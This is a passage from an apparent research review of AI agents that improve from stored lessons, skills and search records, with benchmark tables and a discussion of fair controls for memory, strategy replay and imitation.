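| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 54.50 | 53.88 | 60.35 |
| NarrativeQA, GPT-4o-mini | 38.66 | 37.24 | 39.37 |
| HotpotQA, 56,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini | 64.07 | 62.74 | 66.24 |
| HotpotQA, 224,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini | 60.19 | 61.27 | 61.58 |
| HotpotQA, 448,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini | 59.36 | 61.70 | 61.87 |

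R²-Mem's lessons lowered the score in four of the seven rows. With the 7-billion model, GAM's score is within about a point of the one Wang and colleagues reported, so the two teams' disagreement is about the effect of the lessons. Li's results don't show the large gain on questions about time, where GAM scored 27.79 and R²-Mem 27.68. Li was presenting a rival method and replaced some components of the original systems, and either could have put R²-Mem at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues had just as much reason to want a weak baseline. Both teams found that lessons help the 3-billion model on LoCoMo, so that is the most reliable of R²-Mem's results.

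Li attributes the harm to scaffolds choosing lessons by similarity, because a similar lesson can still be the wrong one. Advice to prefer short answers helps with questions about where something happened but hurts with questions about why, because a short answer leaves out part of the reason. Advice to use the latest event helps with questions about the present but misleads when the question names a date.

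CAVE-Mem therefore first has the agent search and answer without any lesson. Any change to that answer must then pass four checks. It must suit the kind of text in the store (conversation, collected facts or narrative) and give the kind of answer the question requires. It must also stay faithful to the evidence, for example by not shortening a full date to a year. Changes of that type must also have raised scores on other conversations. If a change fails any check, the agent keeps its first answer.

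This policy had the best score in every row, but that is weaker evidence of learning to search than it seems, because most of the permitted changes edit an answer after the search is over, for example by restoring an exact phrase that the summary had lost. Li attributes the largest part of the gain on LoCoMo to fixing answers in the wrong form, which greatly lowers F1, and less to fixing failed retrieval. Li also defined the types of change on LoCoMo, where the lead over the best rival with GPT-4o-mini is 5.85 points, compared with 0.17 to 2.17 on the other tests. In the shortest HotpotQA setting, the final checks changed no answers, so the 2.17-point lead there must have another source, such as a better first answer.

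The idea behind CAVE-Mem is still sound, because a system that stores a lesson without recording when it applies will eventually use it where it doesn't.

### Websites, code and puzzles

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent starts with no stored lessons and adds them as it works through the tasks one at a time. They compared ReasoningBank with other methods, including Synapse, which reuses raw records of successful attempts, and AWM, which extracts routines from successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

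| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Raw records again added little. Distilled lessons added 4.6 to 8.3 points, and the agents needed about one fewer step per task. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, ReasoningBank raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

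Failures contributed to the gain here too. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. AWM extracts routines worth repeating, and a failed attempt doesn't contain one. A system therefore needs a different way to draw lessons from failures.

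In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) had a model keep a single set of notes and revise it while working through a series of questions. The model decides what to keep, correct or delete without being told which of its answers were right. The most striking result was on the Game of 24, where GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99%. Early in the series, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination of the numbers, saved it in the notes, and used it on nearly every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program, and its success rate rose only from 12% to 14%. GPT-4o's improvement is a very clear example of claim 1, but it depends on one saved program.

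Other results look less dramatic against the right baseline. The prompt for the notes also contains detailed instructions for solving problems and using Python. To separate the effect of the notes from that of the instructions, Suzgun and colleagues ran a version with the same instructions but permanently empty notes. In the table, AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

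| Test and model | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty notes | Best version with revised notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2020–2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| MMLU-Pro engineering, GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

On the AIME questions from 2020 to 2024, the score rose by 33.9 points, but 23.4 came from the instructions alone. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, half the gain came from the notes, which amounts to four more correct answers.

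The notes made no difference to GPT-4o's performance on engineering questions, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, did worse on AIME 2024 with notes than with the plain prompt. Suzgun and colleagues think that a weak model produces too few correct solutions for its notes to be useful. Pasting in the whole history of earlier questions and answers was worse than using notes, and cut GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from 20.0% to 6.7%. In R²-Mem, by contrast, the smallest model gained the most. One possible reason is that its evaluator had the correct answers, so a weak model's mistakes were not stored as good advice.

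Lessons can also reduce the reasoning a model needs without raising its score much. In *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), a model examined its past reasoning for recurring steps and turned each into a "behaviour", a short instruction with a name. With relevant behaviours in its prompt, the model used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens and was at least as accurate as before. When it drew behaviours from its own earlier attempts at a problem, its accuracy was up to 10% higher than when it criticised and revised its answer. The "metacognitive" part is the distilling step in the table of the procedure, which does not require claim 3.

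### How much memory it takes

In *Mem²Evolve*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that stores lessons and also tools, which are programs it has written for itself. They filled its memory by running it on part of a benchmark and then tested it on the rest. The agent did better with this initial memory than without it on every benchmark, but most of the gain came from a small amount of memory, and further records added less and less.

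Memory built from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, also helped on seven other benchmarks, about as much as memory built from a quarter of the target benchmark itself. Cheng and colleagues infer that the first records supply most of the broadly useful material. If so, a person might be able to write equally good advice without any records. Comparing the memory with hand-written tips of the same length would show whether the agent's experience adds anything.

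The curve also combines the effects of lessons and tools. When Cheng and colleagues stopped the agent from creating tools, its average score fell by 10.28 points from 70.24. Removing the lessons about carrying out tasks lowered the score by 4.73 points, and removing those about making tools lowered it by 3.13. They also tested rival systems that learn from past runs but have a fixed set of tools. Such a system gains little from a record of failing to open a spreadsheet if it still can't open one. On GAIA, with only web search available, these systems improved on the underlying model by at most 1.28 points.

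### Notes that mislead or go unread

The strongest negative result concerns "skills", folders of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent can consult while it works. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, compared agents on 87 tasks with no skills, with skills that people had prepared, and with skills that the models wrote themselves:

| Agent and model | No skills | Model's own skills | Human-curated skills |
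|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

An earlier version of the benchmark showed a much smaller deficit for self-written skills, averaging 1.3 points according to *SoK* (2026). The larger deficit in the newer version does not count against claim 1, because the models wrote the skills without any record of a past attempt. In a first session, the model read the task and wrote the skill, under an instruction not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill.

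Li and colleagues examined some of the runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill, so the advice can't have caused those failures, and the drop in score must partly reflect something else about the set-up. When an agent did use a skill, it could repeat a mistake that the skill presented as fact. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert the measurements. Both agents that received it ran the script without question and reported a mass that, under the test at the time, was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading.

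Self-written skills help more when a system can test and revise them. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, also found that such skills usually fail to help at the first attempt, but it leaves open whether they would help if an agent kept and corrected them over many tasks. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that improves skills automatically over repeated rounds. On SkillsBench, the system scored 60.7%, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the model wrote in one go. Because the improved skills are task-specific, this is stronger evidence that practice helps on those tasks than that the lessons carry over to others.

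An agent can also ignore a correct record in plain view. In the Meta study *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral state decay". On a long task, an agent works out why a command fails and later treats the same error as new, sometimes while its earlier diagnosis is still in the context window. On a larger scale, the AI Village agents rediscovered lessons they had already written down. In both cases, the agents monitored their work well enough to learn something but did not use it to control what they did later.

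Wu and colleagues' remedy is a second agent, the memory agent, which reads the latest steps at fixed intervals and updates a list of facts and failed attempts. It then decides whether to send the working agent a short reminder. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Opus is the stronger model, so Sonnet may have benefited partly from its judgment about what mattered. When Opus filled both roles, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points.

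According to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, showing the working agent the whole list at every step gave worse results than selective reminders. Using a smaller model without special training as the memory agent lowered performance. These results concern memory within a single task, so they do not show whether an agent improves from one task to the next. But they are another reason not to conclude from a null result that the stored records were useless.

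### What makes a comparison fair

An agent with memory usually uses more compute, which can raise scores by itself, so a fair test gives the agent without memory the same amount. On AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an average of 370 tokens with the plain prompt and 1,831 with the version of the notes that scored 50.0%. When Suzgun and colleagues gave the plain version three attempts and took the most common answer, its score stayed at 23.3%. With the fuller instructions and empty notes, voting gave 33.3%. This suggests that extra compute doesn't explain the whole gain, but the control is inexact because even three attempts used fewer tokens than the notes did.

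ReasoningBank provides a better comparison. On the shopping tasks, taking the best of five attempts without memory gave 42.2%, while a single attempt with memory gave 49.7%. Judging attempts and distilling lessons from them also takes computing time, but the difference is hard to attribute to extra attempts. R²-Mem also saves tokens overall. With the 7-billion-parameter model, producing the lessons took about 0.54 million tokens, not counting the searches they came from, and the nine test conversations then needed 5.1 million fewer tokens.

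The opposite bias is also possible. In *FinSkillBench*, the agent has to write its skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns, so writing the skill leaves fewer turns for solving the task. If researchers leave out the runs that hit the limit, the scores overstate how well the agent would do in practice.

A test of learning should use tasks the agent has not seen, because an agent that meets the same task twice can repeat its earlier answer. R²-Mem's main test uses different conversations for lessons and for testing, and Wang and colleagues saw similar results when they took the lessons from other conversations. But the questions are still of the same few types, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that lessons may become less useful when later searches differ more from earlier ones. The Game of 24 puzzles are all alike, which is why one program could solve nearly all of them.

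WebArena's tasks share a handful of websites, so a lesson may record only where a page is, rather than anything general about finding things. Ouyang and colleagues cite gains on tasks that span several sites as evidence that their lessons transfer, but there are only 29 of these tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement from 10.3% to 13.8% is one extra task. A better test is the part of Mind2Web, another set of website tasks, that requires transfer to unfamiliar domains. With lessons, Flash got 36.6% of individual steps right, up from 31.9% without them, but it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%.

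Notes used in a test should not contain the answers, because the answers alone can raise the score. The best result for a self-written skill on SkillsBench came from a task to stop a web page from shifting as it loads. The model wrote the skill in the same environment as the test. The skill named the faulty components, listed every page element that the test would check and gave an order for the repairs. The agent passed every time with this skill and never with the human-curated one, which contained only general guidance.

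Wang and colleagues guard against leaks by telling the model to leave concrete facts out of its lessons. Their evaluator is given correct answers only for the questions that supply the lessons. Li's final check uses results from every conversation except the one being tested. SkillsBench automatically checks human-curated skills and rejects file names, numbers and expected outputs taken from a task. Anyone judging a claim of improvement can do a similar check by hand by comparing the stored notes with the test questions.

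## Testing whether the search strategy itself changes

Claim 2 is that search records help by changing the search strategy. To establish it, an experimenter has to show that the records changed the strategy and that this change explains the better results. Both are hard to show for an agent that reads lessons in its prompt. Its strategy isn't written down, so an observer has to infer it from what the agent does. A lesson that changes the strategy may also contain a useful fact, which could improve the results by itself.

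*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026; "RSI" stands for "recursive self-improvement") avoids this problem by putting the search strategy in a separate program. Because the strategy is code, anyone can compare successive versions, and an experimenter can freeze it while the rest of the system runs as before.

### How Dream-RSI revises its strategy

Dream-RSI searches for computer programs that solve a given problem, such as a faster routine for a graphics chip. A language model, called the discovery agent, writes the programs, and a fixed evaluator tests and scores them. The search strategy determines which earlier attempts to build on, how many new ones to run at once and when to stop.

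A round of searching produces a tree of attempts. The root is the starting point, and each attempt is stored with its files and score below the one it built on. At each step, the strategy can extend a branch from its latest attempt or start a new branch at the root. In most experiments, it could run ten attempts at once and up to 110 in a round.

After the round, the scaffold uses the tree to try out other strategies. Suppose the search made eight attempts on one branch, then opened a second branch and found its best program there on the second attempt. Another strategy starts at the root of the same tree, with everything below the root hidden. Each time it requests an attempt, the scaffold reveals the recorded one and its score. If this strategy switches to the second branch after two attempts on the first, it reaches the best program after four attempts instead of ten. Replaying takes little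 compute because the discovery agent writes nothing and the evaluator doesn't run.

A language model then reads how the current strategy did in these replays and rewrites the strategy's code. The scaffold replays the new version on every tree stored so far, and the model uses the results to write another. After three rewrites, the scaffold picks the version with the best average replay score, or keeps the current one if none beats it. The chosen version directs the next round of real search, which adds another tree. The models, the evaluator and the rest of the software stay the same throughout.

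Other systems test new strategies in the real search, so they have to use some of their attempts to find out whether a new strategy is any good. In *EvoX* (2026), a model writes a new strategy whenever progress stalls, and Ahmed and colleagues' agent Organon rewrites its search code between batches of attempts.

### How replay scores a strategy

The replay score rewards a strategy for getting close to the best recorded result with few calls to the discovery agent, where each call stands for one attempt. Every strategy has a setting for how freely it spends calls, and the scaffold replays it at five values of that setting. Each replay ends after some number of calls $n$ with a quality $a$, which is the best score it revealed divided by the best score in the tree. The scaffold discards a replay if another did at least as well on both counts and better on one. It then sorts the rest by number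 of calls and computes

$$V = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(a_j - a_{j-1})(B - n_j)$$

where $B$ is the number of attempts in the tree, $L$ is the number of replays that remain and $a_0 = 0$. In words, the formula multiplies each gain in quality by the share of the recorded attempts that the strategy had not yet used, so early gains count for more. The full score also subtracts a penalty for making attempts one after another when they could have run in parallel.

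Take a tree with 10 attempts and ignore the penalty. On a thrifty setting, one strategy stops after 2 calls with 60% of the best score, and on a freer setting it stops after 5 calls with 100%. Its score is

$$\frac{0.6 \times (10-2) + 0.4 \times (10-5)}{10} = 0.68$$

A second strategy reaches the same two levels after 4 and 9 calls, and scores

$$\frac{0.6 \times (10-4) + 0.4 \times (10-9)}{10} = 0.40$$

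Both strategies end up with the same program, and the first wins because it gets there sooner.

Replay can't reward a strategy for discovering something new, because no strategy can exceed 100% of the best recorded score. It also has no results for attempts past the end of a recorded branch. The recorded results might have been different if the attempts had been made in another order, because the discovery agent reads earlier attempts before it writes a new one. The chosen version is certain to do at least as well as the current one on the recorded trees, since the current one is among the candidates, but only a new search can show whether it does better elsewhere.

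### Comparing it with a strategy that stays fixed

Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with a system that had the same discovery agent, evaluator, starting strategy and limit on calls per round, but never revised its strategy. The discovery agent is instructed to read every earlier proposal, so both systems could learn from their records as text. Only Dream-RSI could also use its records to change its strategy, so the comparison directly tests claim 2.

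In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write a fast program for the Lasso, a statistical method that selects the most useful variables in a dataset. The table shows how long the resulting programs took, in milliseconds, on six datasets not used in the search.

| Dataset | Fixed strategy | Dream-RSI |
|---|---|---|
| RCV1 | 19,550.1 | 14,616.0 |
| Gisette | 1,861.8 | 2,841.0 |
| DNA | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Duke Breast | 28.4 | 32.5 |
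| Leukemia | 26.1 | 30.2 |
| Colon | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Average | 3,587.1 | 2,931.0 |
| Calls used in the search | 550 | 317 |

Dream-RSI used 42% fewer calls, and its program was 18% faster on average. But the program was faster only on RCV1, which takes so long to run that it dominates the average, and slower on the other five datasets. During the search, the evaluator combined running times by their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes. By that measure, Dream-RSI's program was about 13% slower on these six datasets. The result with another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, is more convincing. Dream-RSI used 1,879 calls compared with 3,200, and its program was faster on five of the six datasets and about 8% faster by the geometric mean.

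The fixed strategy used 1.7 times as many calls as Dream-RSI. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported a reduction of up to 162 times, but that figure compares Dream-RSI's 317 calls with the 51,200 used by SimpleTES, a different system running on a different model. Neither figure counts the work of rewriting the strategy, though five rounds need only about a dozen rewrites.

Four other tasks were to write fast programs for a graphics chip. On VGG16 and LayerNorm, Dream-RSI's programs matched the final speed of the fixed strategy's, but the fixed strategy needed 2.43 and 1.79 times as many attempts. On ConvDiv and ConvMax, the two used a similar number of attempts, and Dream-RSI's programs ran 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast as the fixed strategy's. Results were closer on three mathematical problems, where Dream-RSI did slightly better on one, tied on another, and did slightly worse on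 the third, an autocorrelation problem (1.456375 against 1.456001, where lower is better).

The ninth task was to improve the software around a model that carries out command-line tasks. Dream-RSI raised the score from 72.5% to 80.9%, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test the fixed strategy on this task because another full search would have cost over $100,000. This result therefore can't show that revising the strategy caused the improvement.

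Revising the strategy helped on most of the tasks with a proper comparison. But a language model writes different programs each time it runs, and Zheng and colleagues report only one search for each system, task and model. Repeating the searches could easily reverse a difference as small as the one on autocorrelation.

The records also show that the strategy changed. On ConvDiv, the number of attempts per round fell from 110 to 50 while the programs were improving. When progress levelled off, the number rose again, and further improvements followed.

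Zheng and colleagues then tested whether older records matter. Dream-RSI's performance on ConvDiv was 1.90 when it replayed strategies on all its trees and 1.59 when it used only the latest round's tree. They suggest that a strategy fitted to one tree becomes too cautious, which is plausible because the replay score rewards stopping as soon as the best recorded program is found. However, the version with all the trees made 786 calls and the other made 430, so the extra calls may explain some or all of the difference.

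### Using a strategy on a different problem

If a revised strategy also works on a new problem, saved solutions can't explain the gain. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Dream-COP* with a similar replay system, which searches for programs that solve planning problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities or packing items into as few bins as possible. Their fixed strategy opens six branches in each of ten rounds and makes four attempts on each branch, for a total of 240 attempts. The learned strategies can distribute these attempts differently or stop early.

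Xu and colleagues print one learned strategy in full. It extends a branch that has improved recently and is close to the best score so far, and it sometimes returns to a paused branch that once made a large gain. If no branch looks good enough, it opens a new one or stops. In a search for a packing program, another learned strategy left its first branch after two disappointing attempts, tried others and returned to the first at step 20. The attempt at that step, the eighth on the branch, produced the best program of the run. The fixed strategy would not have made that attempt, because it stops every branch after four attempts.

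To test transfer, Xu and colleagues froze the code of the final strategy from one problem and used it on another. The figures for packing and scheduling show how far the solutions were from a reference value, and lower is better in every row.

| Strategy learned on | Used on | Fixed strategy | Transferred strategy | Strategy learned on the problem itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City tours | Packing | 2.11% | 1.06% | 1.20% |
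| Packing | Factory scheduling | 0.194% | 0.087% | 0.041% |
| Factory scheduling | City tours (length) | 9.45 | 8.99 | 8.96 |

The transferred strategies beat the fixed one in all three cases and used 25% to 64% fewer attempts. This is the clearest evidence for claim 2 so far, although Xu and colleagues made only one run for each row. But finding such a strategy may not have required the records. The fixed strategy makes four attempts on every branch, however well the branch is doing, and a programmer could probably write a better rule without looking at any past search. A fairer comparison would be with a hand-written rule that drops weak branches and extends strong ones.

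### Reading the records or replaying them

Most of the systems in the previous section turn records into text for the model to read. Zheng and colleagues also tried this on ConvDiv. They summarised earlier attempts as advice about which directions to take and added it to the discovery agent's prompt, once with the fixed strategy and once with Dream-RSI. Both searches ended with slower programs than without the advice, but replaying the records had roughly doubled the fixed strategy's performance on the same task.

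This result matters for claim 2 because it separates two uses of the same history. Advice about directions influences what the agent writes, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that it narrowed the search. Replay changes only where the attempts go and doesn't restrict what the agent writes. If the pattern holds more widely, a model can read an accurate summary of its past searches and search worse as a result.

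One task, with one model and one way of writing the advice, can't establish that. The agent had instructions to read every earlier proposal whether or not it got the advice, so the test compared the full records with the full records plus a summary, much like theahura's test of adding transcripts to notes. The advice was also about which solutions to pursue, not how to search. Lessons in the prompt can help, though, as ReasoningBank's did on web tasks.

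Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDiscover* that advice about how to search helped. In their system, which also searches for programs, a second model reads the transcripts after each session and writes guidance for the next. This model is instructed to describe which ways of thinking worked and to leave the choice of what to try to the searching agent. To measure the effect, the researchers ran a scheduling task five times without guidance. They copied each run at three points, added one round of guidance to the copy and let both versions continue.

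With guidance, the next agent beat the previous best score within two attempts in 73% of the 15 comparisons, against 33% without it. The final score with guidance was higher in 10 comparisons, equal in 2 and lower in 3. Because each pair started from the same state, luck earlier in the run can't explain the difference. But the 15 pairs come from only five runs of one task. The model that wrote the guidance, Claude Opus 4.6, is also much stronger than the one that searched, Claude Haiku 4.5, so its advice might have helped even if it had never seen the transcripts.

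In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues had a model read the records and rewrite the strategy's code, then used the new code without replaying it first. The results stayed close to those of the fixed strategy. The version with replay did better than the version without it on 15 of 500 packing problems, worse on 2 and the same on 483. A sign test gives p = 0.002, so the programs are unlikely to be equally good on such problems. This is weaker evidence that the two ways of searching differ, since each produced only three programs. The version with replay could also choose among up to 16 new strategies before each round, while the version without it had only one.

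Even so, the experiment suggests that a model's own diagnosis of its past searches is a poor guide to a better strategy without an external check, such as the replay score in Dream-RSI and Dream-COP.

### When saved advice makes no difference

In these two systems, the strategy is code and the scaffold carries it out. But an agent can ignore a strategy written as advice, as the AI Village agents often did. *EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice with agents that look for formulas to predict the next ten-minute returns of 60 cryptocurrency pairs. The scaffold combines up to 30 formulas in a portfolio, and the score is the correlation between the portfolio's predictions and the actual returns.

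As such an agent works, it adds to its experiment history, its portfolio and its "capabilities", which is what Li and colleagues call the skills, tools and written procedures it saves for later. They first compared agents that could update their capabilities with agents that could not. The table shows the average final score on the data the agents worked with.

| Model | Runs | Fixed capabilities | Updated capabilities |
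|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 | 0.0609 | 0.0616 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 0.0682 | 0.0681 |

Agents with updated capabilities did slightly worse with both models on later data that the agents never saw, but all the differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

The second comparison isolates the effect of the capabilities better, because the history and the portfolio were the same in both conditions. Li and colleagues copied six of the Qwen runs after a quarter and after three quarters of the budget. Some copies kept the capabilities the agent had built up, and others went back to the initial set. Across 48 continuations, the accumulated capabilities gave no consistent advantage. Among the copies made after a quarter of the budget, those that kept the accumulated capabilities went on to gain 0.0016, and those that went back to the initial set gained 0.0020.

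Every copy could still read the full history and change course as a result, so this isn't quite a test of changing the strategy. Li and colleagues also found no clear effect on the agents' behaviour, including how varied their formulas were and how often they switched to a different kind of formula after a rejection. The saved capabilities therefore seem to fail the first requirement of claim 2, because they didn't noticeably change how the agents searched. We can't tell from this experiment whether a real change would have helped.

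It could also have missed a useful effect. In the first comparison, the statistical interval for the Qwen runs extends from a loss of 0.0012 to a gain of 0.0027. Once their portfolios were full, the Qwen agents improved them by only about 0.0015 to 0.0022 on average, so the interval includes gains larger than that entire improvement.

Li and colleagues also examined the effect of a rule that one agent had made for itself. In two batches, the agent had discarded 11 of 12 formulas without submitting them because they fell short of thresholds it had set. When Li and colleagues restored the portfolio and tested each discarded formula, they found that four of the 11 would have improved it. The agent could not learn this because it never received scores for the formulas it discarded.

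But when they submitted all the discarded formulas in order, three of those four made the portfolio worse, because earlier additions had already changed it. Dream-RSI's replays assume that an attempt is worth the same whenever it is made, which would have been wrong in this task.

### Whose metacognition is it?

Dream-RSI as a whole has a loop of monitoring and control, but it is again unclear how much of that loop the model itself carries out. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) provides a distinction that helps answer this. It defines metacognitive learning as using knowledge of the learner, the task and the available strategies to plan what and how to learn, and then evaluating the results. Such learning is extrinsic when people design these steps in advance and intrinsic when the agent carries them out itself.

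People program every agent, including one that reflects on its learning, but Liu and van der Schaar argue that whether its metacognition is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on who controls the learning while it is happening. They call STaR mostly extrinsic because it trains a model on its own correct solutions by a procedure that never changes. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is more intrinsic because it tracks its skills and chooses its next task based on them. But its method of acquiring skills is fixed, and in 2025 Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revised how they learn.

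In Dream-RSI, the decisions are divided up as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| When to review past searches | The scaffold, after every round |
| What counts as a better strategy | Zheng and colleagues, through the replay score |
| What went wrong in a replay | The model, using categories from its prompt |
| How to change the strategy | The model, under detailed written rules |
| Which version to use | The scaffold, by the highest score |

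The model contributed less than the table suggests, because its prompt contains several pages of rules. These distinguish failures that the discovery agent can repair from those it can't, and specify what mixture of promising, new and failed branches to try at each step. They also cover when to search more widely and when to go deeper. One rule requires the model to make the strategy try more often if progress has levelled off and the replays suggest that further attempts would help. On ConvDiv, the strategy did make more attempts once progress had levelled off. People had written the rule for this beforehand, although the behaviour looked like a system noticing that it was stuck.

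Dream-RSI therefore falls between the two extremes, close to what Liu and van der Schaar call hierarchical guidance, in which people set the goals and limits and the agent manages its learning within them. It goes further than Voyager by revising how it explores, but the procedure for making those revisions stays fixed, so its self-improvement is less recursive than the name implies.

AgentDiscover is closer to the intrinsic end. Its agent decides which past attempts to look up, when to abandon an idea and when to end a session. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe this as the agent taking over the monitoring and control of its own search. After each submission, though, the scaffold still gives the agent the distance to the target and a reminder to switch ideas if the scores suggest that it is stuck.

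This freedom makes claim 2 harder to test. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not yet analysed which strategies their agents use, and without separate strategy code they would have to reconstruct those strategies from the logs. Dream-RSI gives the model less control but makes a change of strategy much easier to prove.

Liu and van der Schaar expect extrinsic loops to fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows the loops, though they say this still needs systematic study. Dream-COP provides a little evidence against the prediction about changing tasks, since strategies from a human-designed loop carried over to new problems. But those problems were all of a similar kind, and the strategies accessed them through the same interface.

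Neither replay system establishes claim 3. Like Organon's limit on the size of changes, a learned strategy may reflect the model's weaknesses or only the task. Xu and colleagues moved strategies between problems but always used the same model, so their test can't show which explanation is right.

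## Ruling out imitation of earlier transcripts

An agent whose records change how it searches may only be imitating those records. Imitation here means improving by copying the content or form of earlier transcripts, without judging one's own search. It can make claim 1 true, and claim 2 if the agent copies a way of searching, but it can't support claim 3, which requires the agent to use knowledge of its own abilities.

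### Four explanations and their controls

Suppose an agent has to find out when a railway bridge opened, and the scaffold has added to the agent's prompt the record of an earlier search about another bridge. In that record, two queries failed, the agent wrote that it should try local newspapers, and the next query found the date in a newspaper archive. The agent finds the new date faster than it would have without this record.

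It may simply have copied something useful, such as the address of the archive. It may also have continued a familiar form. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which someone fails, reflects and then succeeds, so a record that begins this way may make success more likely whatever the reflection contains. The record also makes the prompt longer and may lead the model to write more or try more often, which can raise scores by itself. And trying local newspapers is good advice for anyone with this question. None of these explanations involves metacognition, and an experimenter can test for each of them:

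| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text or compute | Notes of equal length with no relevant content, and equal compute | The irrelevant notes help as much as the records |
| Generic good advice | Another model's records | They help as much as the agent's own |
| Familiar form | Records with successes and failures swapped | They help as much as correct records |
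| Copied content | A changed environment where the old strategy fails | The agent repeats the old strategy and does worse than with no records |
| Copied content | A new kind of search | The records stop helping |

### A model that learned to improve by imitation

Continuing a familiar pattern might seem able to produce only the appearance of progress. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that it can produce real progress. They started with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn rewards. They ran it on many small tasks and saved the complete histories, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilful ones. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each action from everything before it in the history. Training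 minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action at step $t$ of history $n$, $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to then, $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the action. Nothing in this formula rewards success. Where the original program made a bad move, the network scores well by predicting the bad move. But the programs improved over time, so to predict their later actions, the network has to work out from the earlier attempts what a better attempt would look like.

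In one test, the network had to find an invisible goal in a room of 9 × 9 squares. It observed only its own position, received a reward at the goal and had 20 steps per attempt. Although its weights stayed fixed, it explored the room, found the goal and returned to it in later attempts. In another test, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Its performance became nearly optimal, although its training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 6,500 possible arrangements.

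The control, an identical network trained only on expert behaviour, mostly failed to explore or improve. When Laskin and colleagues filled its context with the attempts of a half-trained program, it stayed at about that program's level, while the network trained on learning histories kept improving. To become nearly optimal, that network needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts, so it was using the record of what it had just done.

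Claim 1 holds for this network, and its behaviour changes from exploring to going straight to the goal. But the rule behind the change (explore until there is a reward, then return to it) was already in its weights before the test. The network had learned to predict what an improving program does next, though someone who saw only the test might conclude that it had noticed its failures and decided to search differently.

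The network still did more than copy particular moves. In a further test, it chose repeatedly among ten options. The rewards had usually been under odd-numbered options during training, but were now usually under even-numbered ones. The network learned this almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it had acquired a procedure that responds to rewards.

The study used small games and a network trained only on them, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot improves in this way. It does show that improvement across attempts doesn't prove self-evaluation, even if the improvement is large and the tasks are new.

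### Reading the pattern of results

An invented experiment shows how the controls work together. In each of five conditions, an agent answers 200 new questions by searching the web. No record contains an answer to any of these questions. The table shows two possible sets of results, with made-up figures.

| Condition | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 40% | 40% |
| Irrelevant notes of equal length | 43% | 42% |
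| Another model's records | 55% | 50% |
| Own records | 56% | 60% |
| Own records, outcomes swapped | 54% | 38% |

Chance alone will produce some differences. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ tasks each, the 95% margin on the difference is about

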